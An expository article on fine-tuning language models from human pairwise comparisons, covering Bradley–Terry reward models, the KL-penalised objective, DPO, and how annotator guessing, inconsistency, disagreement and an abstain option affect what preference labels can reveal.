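# Fine-tuning from human comparisons: noisy labels, forced choices and the option to abstain

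## How a model is trained from human comparisons

Fine-tuning from human comparisons adjusts a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, and usually after a round of imitation, in which it learns from example answers that people have written. A model at that stage can produce both good and bad answers, and developers want it to favour the good ones. For most everyday requests, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can recognise the better of two answers side by side, and they do this more consistently than they give scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports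 that people in early trials had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores.

The annotators who compare the responses misclick, guess, change their minds and disagree with one another. Training converts their choices into a numerical score, including the choices affected by these problems.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Suppose the prompt is "What does 'segmentation fault' mean?" and a language model produces two responses. Response A is a single sentence explaining that the program tried to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Response B gives the same explanation and adds that a common cause is a pointer to the wrong place. An annotator reads both and picks B. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. In the simplest version of the method, the row doesn't record how sure the annotator was.

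Many such rows are used to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model in which the final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. For example, the fitted reward model might give B a score of 1.4 and A a score of 0.4.

The developers then fine-tune the language model, which is called the policy. It writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. No annotator takes part in this step, so the annotators' comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators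 ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the scores, even for a policy with 175 billion.

### Only the gap between two scores counts

Turning clicks into scores takes an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams from their results. It makes the chance of preferring B to A depend on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

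$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reward model and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, states that one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

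Fitting the reward model then means finding scores under which the recorded labels are as probable as possible. For a row with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. With B ahead of A by 1, a label in favour of B costs 0.31 and a label in favour of A costs 1.31. If B were ahead by 3, the two costs would be 0.05 and 3.05. The slope matters as much as the cost, because the slope is what moves the scores. At a gap of 3 it is about 0.05 for a label that agrees with the reward model and 0.95 for one that contradicts it, a ratio of twenty to one. So the labels with the most influence are the contradicting ones, and the loss is the same whether the reward model was wrong or the annotator's finger slipped.

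Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues state in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within a prompt don't show whether a 1.4 on a coding question is better than a 0.9 on a poem. Developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, after which the gap between two scores no longer converts directly into a preference probability.

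Before any such rescaling, the size of a gap is meaningful because the loss ties it to how lopsided the labels are. If 73% of labels on similar pairs favour B, the best-fitting gap is 1. If the annotators become more erratic and the share drops to 60%, the best-fitting gap drops to 0.41, even though the two responses haven't changed. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response in such a dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so no single pair has a recorded percentage and the network has to infer it from similar pairs.

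### Reward against distance

A policy that chased the learned reward without restraint would soon be writing text unlike anything the annotators had judged. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent continuations from unconstrained training even on a simple task, positive sentiment. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

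The policy is $\pi$ and the starting model, or reference model, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It is the average, over responses written by the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and it was 0.02 for InstructGPT. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. A penalty that is too weak can lead to over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

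The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and that B leads by a gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes B 2.7 times as often as A. With $\beta = 0.1$ it writes B about 22,000 times as often. More than a quarter of the labels would have gone to A, and A has all but vanished. That is the optimum on paper, and a real training run can stop well short of it, but it shows how a modest majority among annotators can become near-certainty in a model.

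For the objective above, a reward model must get the sizes of the gaps between rewards right as well as the order of the responses, because the gaps determine how far the policy moves. Sun and colleagues argue that the right order is enough, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. Their argument is correct for choosing the best of several finished candidates.

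### Folding the two steps into one

Direct preference optimization, DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and rearrange it so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and only gaps count, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. Putting what is left into the cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss for one row:

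$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now also serves as the reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The two models are identical when training begins, so the difference in implicit reward between any two responses is zero. Each comparison then pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and the push is stronger when the implicit rewards currently rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

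DPO trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without the loop in which the policy writes new responses and receives scores for them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with lower complexity and steadier training. In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based training on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Many variants followed. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, a single-author preprint, compared 33 objectives and concluded that ten of them, including DPO, are algebraically the same objective, meaning that they lead to the same ordering of responses. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption about the annotators.

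### What an annotator may answer

Under a forced choice, an annotator comparing the two earlier explanations of a segmentation fault must choose A or B, and guesses if unsure. Other formats may also allow a tie or a skip. A tie means that the responses are about equally good. An experienced programmer might call one because A is pleasantly short and B is pleasantly complete. A skip, also called an abstention, means that the annotator declined to judge the pair for any reason. An annotator might skip because half of response B failed to load, or because it is late and the next pair looks easier.

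An annotator who has never written code may read two responses to a coding question carefully and still be unable to tell which is better. Some studies offer her a not-sure option, which they count either as a tie or as a skip. Counting it as a tie implies that the reward gap between the responses is close to zero, but her uncertainty reflects what she knows and is compatible with a gap of any size. One response might contain a blunder that a programmer would spot immediately.

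### Why the same pair gets different labels

Several labels on this pair may well differ, for largely unrelated reasons. An annotator may slip, meaning B but clicking A. Slips happen on easy pairs too, at a rate that needn't fall as the gap between the responses grows. An annotator may also see so little difference between A and B that the choice is close to a coin toss. A person's judgement also changes over time. Someone who likes B's extra detail in the morning may prefer A for its brevity forty long responses later. This is inconsistency, where one annotator gives different answers to the same question. Finally, people differ in stable ways. Every time they are asked, beginners may want the common cause spelled out and experts may not. This is disagreement, and it doesn't involve an error by any annotator.

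Bradley–Terry reduces all of this to one probability. In what Sun and colleagues call the canonical reading of the formula, each annotator is perfectly predictable and has a personal bias towards some responses. The randomness comes from drawing the annotator out of a population, and if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula results if the randomness is in the act of judging instead. So a 73% preference for B may mean that 73% of people always choose B, or that every person chooses B 73% of the time. The reward model scores B 1 point higher in both cases. The difference matters to a developer, because in the first case about a quarter of users would always prefer the other response.

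Agreement rates don't separate the sources of disagreement either. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With two-way choices, that rate would result if 55% of the pairs were coin tosses and annotators were unanimous on the other 45%, or if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.6 and annotators chose independently. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators picked the best of four texts. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They attributed this disagreement to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially for similar outputs, and reported that people who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal.

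Simulation makes it easier to study each kind of annotator behaviour separately. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used artificial annotators for simulated robot tasks. Different settings made their choices more random as the gap in reward between two clips shrank, flipped 10% of labels to mimic outright mistakes, or set thresholds below which the annotator skipped a pair or declared a tie. The two learning algorithms tested coped fairly well with correct labels, ties and skips, but often did poorly with flipped or random labels. On one of the harder tasks, a walking four-legged robot, annotators that declared ties or skipped pairs even produced better results than one that always picked the better clip. The tasks involved robots rather than text. Every simulated annotator also used the same hidden reward, so the benchmark doesn't capture stable differences between people.

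### How ties and skips dropped out

The approach took its modern form outside language tasks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions told them to choose "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The Atari version asked them to use "can't tell" sparingly. For a pendulum-balancing task, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many can't-tells where it had swung off the screen.

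A choice counted fully for the chosen clip, and a tie counted half for each. The loss for a tie is therefore $-\tfrac12 \log P - \tfrac12 \log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted chance of preferring the left clip. This loss is lowest when the two clips' scores are equal, so training on a tie draws the scores together. Other models treat a tie as a separate outcome. Pairs judged incomparable were left out of the database.

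Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for annotator errors. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate however obvious the choice. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}) + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%. The loss from one label that contradicts the model's prediction is then at most about 3.0, whereas under the plain formula it has no limit.

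On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as error-free synthetic labels and equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, human labels performed as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. The paper lists human error and inconsistency between contractors among the possible causes of the shortfall.

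Language-model work soon left ties out of the training data. Ziegler and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, asked annotators to pick the best of four texts, so that each reading of the prompt covered more options. The labelling company returned each answer as one of four numbers, with no value for a tie or a skip. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, using an interface that had a Skip button and encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but the developers dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 could indicate how strong their preference was. The company left out comparisons at the weakest strength and treated the rest as wins of equal weight, so it didn't train on ties either.

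Of the three papers, only Ziegler and colleagues forced annotators to choose a winner on the screen. In the two 2022 papers, annotators could express indifference, or something near it, but the developers later removed those answers from the training set. They probably did this for convenience, since the plain loss accepts only a winner and a loser, although the half-and-half label of 2017 already offered a way to include indifferent answers. Three papers from two companies are limited evidence about the whole field, but these were influential projects.

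### Where people still do the comparing

In 2026 human comparisons are one source of reward among several. AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe versions in which people contribute only a written rubric and a model labels the pairs according to it. In other cases a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final number in a calculation with the known answer or by running tests on code. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such verifier-based objectives alongside preference rewards. Some newer algorithms don't need pairs. GRPO, for example, scores each response against the average of a batch. Gaikwad notes that it was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

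A checker, however, only works where an answer can be verified. A test suite cannot determine which explanation of a segmentation fault is more useful to a beginner, or judge tone, tact or the handling of a delicate request. For these, developers still depend on people's preferences, collected either directly or through a model that stands in for people. None of these works measures what share of a current commercial model's training comes from each source.

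People also compare finished models to rank them. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena that had collected more than 1.7 million human comparisons among 130 models by 2024. Researchers also reuse old labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from which the company had removed the weakest preferences in 2022. To test whether those reward models pick better responses, the researchers had each one choose among eight candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models judged the choices.

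## What a forced choice records and what it hides

When annotators must choose between two responses, very different groups of people can produce the same vote count. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40, the Bradley–Terry model treats the result as a mild preference for the winner, with a reward gap of 0.41. Collecting more forced-choice votes doesn't help to tell these groups apart.

### Three populations with the same count

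Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B once each, and 60 pick A. Three kinds of population could produce this split. In a wavering population, every annotator picks A 60% of the time. In a divided population, 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B. In a guessing population, 20 people clearly prefer A and the other 80 have no preference. Those 80 must still choose, so they guess, and about 40 of them pick A.

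If the same people are asked the same question again, a wavering annotator picks A twice or B twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. In the divided population, everyone repeats their answer. In the guessing population, the 20 who prefer A repeat their answer and half of the 80 guessers repeat theirs by chance, so 60% of answers are repeated.

An abstain button changes the results only in the guessing population. Nobody in the divided or wavering population uses it, since even a wavering annotator prefers one response whenever she answers, though she might prefer the other tomorrow. In the guessing population, 80% abstain and the other 20% all choose A.

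With only 100 people, asking twice easily identifies the divided population but doesn't reliably distinguish the other two. About 52 people in the wavering population would repeat their answer, plus or minus 5 by chance, compared with about 60 in the guessing population, with nearly the same spread. Asking five times works better, because 9% of the wavering population would give the same answer every time, compared with 25% of the guessing population. But people get bored with repeated questions and remember their earlier answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity? (2026)* points out that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user.

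The guessing population has real counterparts, which survey researchers have known about for decades. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. They accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering a political question, and they expect the problem mainly where annotators judge values or unfamiliar matters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) provides some evidence from Chatbot Arena, where users comparing two models can declare a tie. Among pairs of models whose decisive votes split almost evenly, the median tie rate was 21.1%, and the rate fell as the margin between the models grew. Users who declared a tie would have had to pick a winner under a forced choice.

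### What anonymous votes determine

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of the example. It describes each annotator's view of a given pair with two numbers. $a$ is the chance that she has no binary preference when asked, because she finds the responses equally good, finds them impossible to compare, or refuses to judge. $m$ is her lean, the chance that she prefers A minus the chance that she prefers B. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1, a wavering annotator has a lean of 0.2, and a pure guesser has $a = 1$ and a lean of 0.

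Three quantities then describe the population:

- The net direction $\mu$ is the average lean.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of the lean from one annotator to another.
- The share without a binary preference $\alpha$ is the average of $a$.

The variance is between people, so an annotator who keeps changing her mind adds nothing to $\tau$ if everyone else wavers in the same way. The formulas give these values for the three populations:

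| Population | Repeat their answer | Abstain if allowed | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 52% | 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided | 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Guessing | 60% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The last row has a value of 0.16 even though nobody in that population prefers B, because 20 people have a lean of 1 and 80 have a lean of 0, and that difference between people is stable. The term "persistent disagreement" slightly overstates it.

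If the guesses are fair coin tosses, they cancel out on average, and the chance that a randomly chosen annotator votes for A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. Anonymous forced choices therefore identify the net direction, meaning that enough votes would pin down its value, and they identify nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

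$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

The first limit holds because someone who lacks a preference with probability $a$ can't lean further than $1-a$ in either direction. With a net direction of 0.2, at most 80% of the answers can be guesses. The second limit follows from averaging $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$ over the annotators. Saravanan and colleagues also show that every combination within the limits is possible. They construct each one by mixing a group of identical people with a group in which each person always gives the same answer. In the example, the allowed values form a four-sided region, and the three populations are at three of its corners.

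More votes reduce the uncertainty about $\mu$ but don't shrink this region. If a test uses only anonymous votes to tell two such populations apart, its two error rates (mistaking the first for the second, and the reverse) add up to 1, so it does no better than guessing without looking at the data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences (2025)* contains a related result. If each person has their own reward gap for a pair and the labels are anonymous, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much that gap varies between people. An M-estimator chooses parameters by minimizing an average loss over the data, so the result covers DPO and the usual ways of fitting a reward model.

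### What repeats add, and what abstention adds

Repeated answers reveal $\tau$ through a simple subtraction. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different annotators give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Two annotators disagree 48% of the time in all three populations. An annotator contradicts herself 48% of the time in the wavering population, never in the divided one, and 40% of the time in the guessing one. Doubling the difference between the two rates gives 0, 0.96 and 0.16, as in the table.

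Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't identify $\alpha$. In a hypothetical fourth population, half of the annotators pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time. They produce 60 votes for A, and 60% of them repeat their answer, as in the guessing population, yet they all have a preference each time they answer. An abstain button would distinguish the two populations, because it would produce no abstentions in this one and 80% in the guessing population.

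The button shows $\alpha$, the share of people who press it, and $\mu$, the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. It does not show $\tau$, because the wavering and divided populations both give 60 votes for A, 40 for B and no abstentions. Similarly, if 20 people choose A and 80 abstain, they could be 20 committed supporters of A and 80 indifferent people, or 100 identical people who each have a 20% chance of preferring A on a given day.

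So a developer needs both additions to recover all three quantities, and can get them together by showing the same people the same pair twice, with an abstain button each time. Saravanan and colleagues show that this also reveals whether some people abstain habitually, and whether their preferences differ from everyone else's. Separate buttons for ties and skips would also give the share of each, which a single abstain button combines into one total.

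Estimating the variance of the reward gap may not always require asking someone the same question twice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes a dataset of paired labels, where the same person supplies both labels but the two prompts may differ. A second model then learns how the two answers are related. The data must record who gave each label, which is much cheaper than a second round of labelling.

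### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs depend on people abstaining exactly when they have no preference. Suppose half of the 80 guessers feel they ought to answer and guess anyway. The tally becomes 40 for A, 20 for B and 40 abstentions. The net direction is still 0.2, but the estimated share without a preference is half its true size. If people with real preferences abstain, the net direction is wrong too. For example, if 20 of the 40 people who prefer B in the divided population skip the pair because they're in a hurry, the net direction doubles to 0.4 and 20% appear to have no preference, although everyone has one.

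People seem to differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor (2026)*, a study of expert aesthetic judgements, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. This suggests that not everyone declares a tie only when they have no preference, although the study doesn't measure the annotators' private preferences.

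It also matters that the coin is fair, because if guesses lean one way by an unknown amount, we can't recover even the net direction. If 40 people prefer B and 60 have no preference but always click the first response, which happens to be A, then A again gets 60 votes, although everyone with an opinion prefers B. With 60 votes for A, the true net direction could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. *Tracing How Annotators Think (2025)* found no bias towards the first or second response among its annotators. But guessers might still lean towards the longer or more confident answer, and randomizing the order wouldn't remove that.

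The formula also assumes that an annotator's repeated answers are independent apart from their stable lean, which fails when annotators remember what they chose before. If half of a wavering population remembered their first answers and repeated them, 76% of the population would give the same answer again, and the formula would estimate persistent disagreement at 0.48 when the true value is 0.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their result only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs, and they fitted no reward model. The simulations therefore confirm the algebra but can't show whether real annotators behave like the simulated ones.

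### What each case calls for in training

Saravanan and colleagues derive a rule that uses estimates of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ to decide how to handle a pair. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developer should query further or abstain from using the pair. If $\alpha$ is low and $\tau$ is high, the developer should personalize. If both are low, the disagreement is noise to average away. In their main simulation, both thresholds were 0.15, and each of 360 pairs had 512 anonymous votes, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs of answers, and an equal number of answers with an abstain option. The rule reliably recovered all three actions only when it used both the repeats and the answers with an abstain option. With repeats alone, it could never lead to a query. At that threshold, it would even have led the developer to personalize for the guessing population, because 0.16 is just above 0.15.

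Real datasets seldom have close to 512 votes on a pair, and often have only one. Saravanan and colleagues have in mind a smaller calibration set with repeated labels, used alongside ordinary anonymous labels. What a developer learns from that set about one sort of prompt would then have to apply to similar prompts, and the researchers don't test whether it does.

When every annotator wavers in the same way, more votes give a better estimate of how often they prefer each response. A 60% share from 100 votes is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and 1,000 votes would cut that to about 3. More votes won't raise the 60% to 100%, but the fitted reward gap describes a preference that everyone shares. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such weak preferences can be defensible, but they think the reward model shouldn't learn answers that change with the wording or the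 order of presentation.

Collecting more votes from a divided population only measures the split more precisely. Training on the average could make the policy write A almost every time, even though 40% of people would always choose B, so the groups need separate treatment. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) adapt DPO to discover types of annotator and train a mixture of language models accordingly. They can also combine these models into a single policy that minimizes the worst-off group's regret. Their theory requires rankings of at least three responses, because comparisons of two don't identify the types. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) are more cautious and leave items unranked where people disagree.

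Ambiguous instructions can also split annotators into stable groups. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each will apply her reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in that case. A developer who instead trained a separate model for each group would be personalizing the models to differences that a badly written guideline created.

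In the guessing population, the 80 guesses contain no information about which response is better, so training should not update on them. Ordinary training does, and because the guesses split about evenly, they pull the two scores together as recorded ties would. That is a mistake if the annotators couldn't tell which response was better. For the two explanations of a segmentation fault, the developer would do better to leave out the guesses of people who have never programmed and show the pair to programmers.

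## Choosing which answers annotators may give

Leaving guesses out of the training data makes sense if they are no more accurate than coin tosses. For most pairs of responses, nobody can check this because there is no agreed right answer. Researchers who study how people judge images can check it, because they can build pairs with a known right answer. One group has run such a task both with and without a "not sure" button.

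### Counting dots with and without "not sure"

*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 254 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs of images filled with black dots and picked the image with more. One image always had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340. Each person judged 40 pairs under forced choice, with instructions to guess when undecided, and another 40 pairs with "not sure" as a third answer. The order of the two formats was random. The researchers used dots instead of compressed photographs because people sometimes prefer a slightly compressed photograph to the original, which leaves the right answer in doubt.

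Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and participants then had three more seconds to answer. Each format included ten trap questions, with about 450 dots in the fuller image, to catch people who weren't looking. The researchers removed 19 participants who missed three or more traps or left five or more questions unanswered, and analysed the other 235.

For each format they fitted a curve to the share of correct answers, where $x$ is the number of extra dots and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

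$$\psi(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The constant is one-half because a pure guess is right half of the time. People are right 75% of the time when $x$ equals $\mu$, the detection threshold. A "not sure" counted as half a correct answer and half a wrong one.

| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Deviance of the fitted curve (lower is better) | 37.0 | 23.3 |
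| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 100 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Median overall workload, 0 to 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Detection threshold, in extra dots | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| Width of the threshold's 95% interval | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The better fit is the strongest evidence for the third button. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the forced-choice curve (p = 0.008) but not the three-button curve (p = 0.27). Some improvement was inevitable because replacing guesses with halves reduces the variance, but only by about 12%, and the deviance fell by more than a third. The rest of the evidence is weaker. The difference of 0.04 in rank correlation is small next to the 95% intervals, which are 0.13 wide for forced choice and 0.11 wide for the three-button format. The formats differed significantly on only one of six workload scales, mental demand, and the difference was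 2.5 points out of 100.

The interval for the threshold was slightly wider with the third button, so the button did not make the estimate more precise. The thresholds with and without it also differ, and the experiment can't show which is closer to the truth. Jenadeleh and colleagues don't say which is closer, though they recommend the third button overall.

### What the guesses were worth

The published counts suggest that, under forced choice, people were right on roughly 65% of the pairs where they would have preferred to say "not sure". When they had that option, participants used it on 931 of 9,332 questions, or 10%, and 72.5% of the answers they did give were right. If the other 10% had been coin tosses under forced choice, forced-choice accuracy would have been about 70.3%, but it was 71.7%.

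That estimate is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, even before accounting for each person having given many answers. At the low end the guesses were barely better than chance, and at the high end they were more accurate than the answers people gave willingly, which is hard to believe. The estimate also assumes that the third button didn't change how carefully people looked at the other pairs. Still, the best estimate is well above one-half, which would explain at least part of the difference between the thresholds. If the guess would have been right 65% of the time, counting a "not sure" as half right undervalues it, and the curve needs more dots to reach 75%.

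People also gave ordinary answers to most of the hard judgements instead of pressing the third button, "not sure". When the images differed by only two dots, they pressed it 14% of the time, and when they did choose, they were right in 210 of 400 cases, hardly better than chance. When the images differed by 40 dots, they still pressed it 6% of the time.

Forced guesses are noisy but can carry information. In the Bradley–Terry model, being right 65% of the time corresponds to a score gap of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for 72.5%. Developers lose that information if they discard the guesses, but give the guesses too much weight if they record them as ordinary choices.

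Unsure guesses could easily be less reliable for language-model responses than for dots. Someone who glances at two clouds of dots takes in some information about the right answer even when she feels unsure. But someone who has never programmed and must choose between two pieces of code may go by length or confident tone. If she goes by tone and the wrong answer is usually the more confident one, she will be right less than half the time. The dot experiment gives no estimate for that case.

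### The older argument about a third answer

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, have long disagreed about undecided answers. According to Jenadeleh and colleagues, Gustav Fechner accepted them in the nineteenth century and divided them equally between the two alternatives. The practice fell out of favour about a hundred years later with the rise of signal detection theory, which holds that people compare noisy evidence with a cut-off they choose themselves. An undecided answer therefore depends partly on where a person sets the cut-off, and two people with equally good eyesight could give undecided answers at very different rates.

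In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, however, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) object to forced choice because people have habits when they guess, such as favouring one position. With forced choices alone, an experimenter can't separate what people perceived from how they decided, and the researchers argue that a third answer should make this possible. Jenadeleh and colleagues cite two small studies that also support offering a third answer. In one, six people listened for a tone in noise, and letting them answer "not sure" made the procedure slightly more efficient with no loss of reliability. The other, on hearing aids, found that people's answers were more repeatable when they had the option.

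The best evidence for forcing the choice comes from computer graphics. *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested four ways of judging compressed or sharpened photographs. Observers rated single images, rated an image alongside its original, picked the better of two images (forced choice), or moved a marker along a scale to show how much better one image was. They could leave the marker at zero if they saw no difference. Forced choice gave the smallest measurement variance and took the least time. But only 11 observers completed the pairwise experiments, and the method with the zero point also asked them to judge the size of every difference, which is more work than picking the better image. The result is therefore stronger evidence against asking for a precise size than against letting people say they see no difference.

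Survey researchers worry more about effort than perception. A "no opinion" option might let people without an opinion say so honestly, or it might let people with one avoid the work of forming it into an answer, a behaviour called satisficing. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the option attracted the least educated respondents most. It concluded that the option encouraged satisficing and reduced the usable sample without improving the answers. Many survey organizations stopped offering it.

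Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, suspected that this conclusion was too sweeping for online surveys. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and offered a random subset a "don't know" option, though everyone could leave a question blank. Removing the option should leave the balance of opinion unchanged if the people who choose it have opinions but are saving effort, and should pull the balance towards 50–50 if they have no opinion and would have to guess. Offering the option increased non-answers, mostly among people who knew less about politics, and those who gave an opinion despite having the option were more confident in that opinion. The option shifted the estimated balance on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points, but it substantially affected the estimated gap between social groups on less familiar issues.

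Supporters and opponents of an option to abstain both seem to be partly right, depending on how familiar the question is. Offering the option on familiar questions mostly reduces the number of answers collected, but omitting it on obscure ones can make two groups of annotators appear to differ in their preferences when they differ in what they know.

A developer can tell the two uses apart to some extent by checking which items annotators skip. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) reports such data for a different task, in which ten people assigned consumer complaints to product categories and could decline to answer. Individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. The response rate also fell from 97.2% on the tenth of the complaints about which a classifier was most certain to 82.7% on the tenth about which it was least certain. Ideally, annotators skip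 more often as items get harder. An annotator who skips easy and hard items equally often is more likely to be saving effort, or may lack the right training for the whole batch.

### Formats for comparing model responses

Developers of language models have also had to choose among these options, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes their justifications in technical reports as often partial, implicit or absent.

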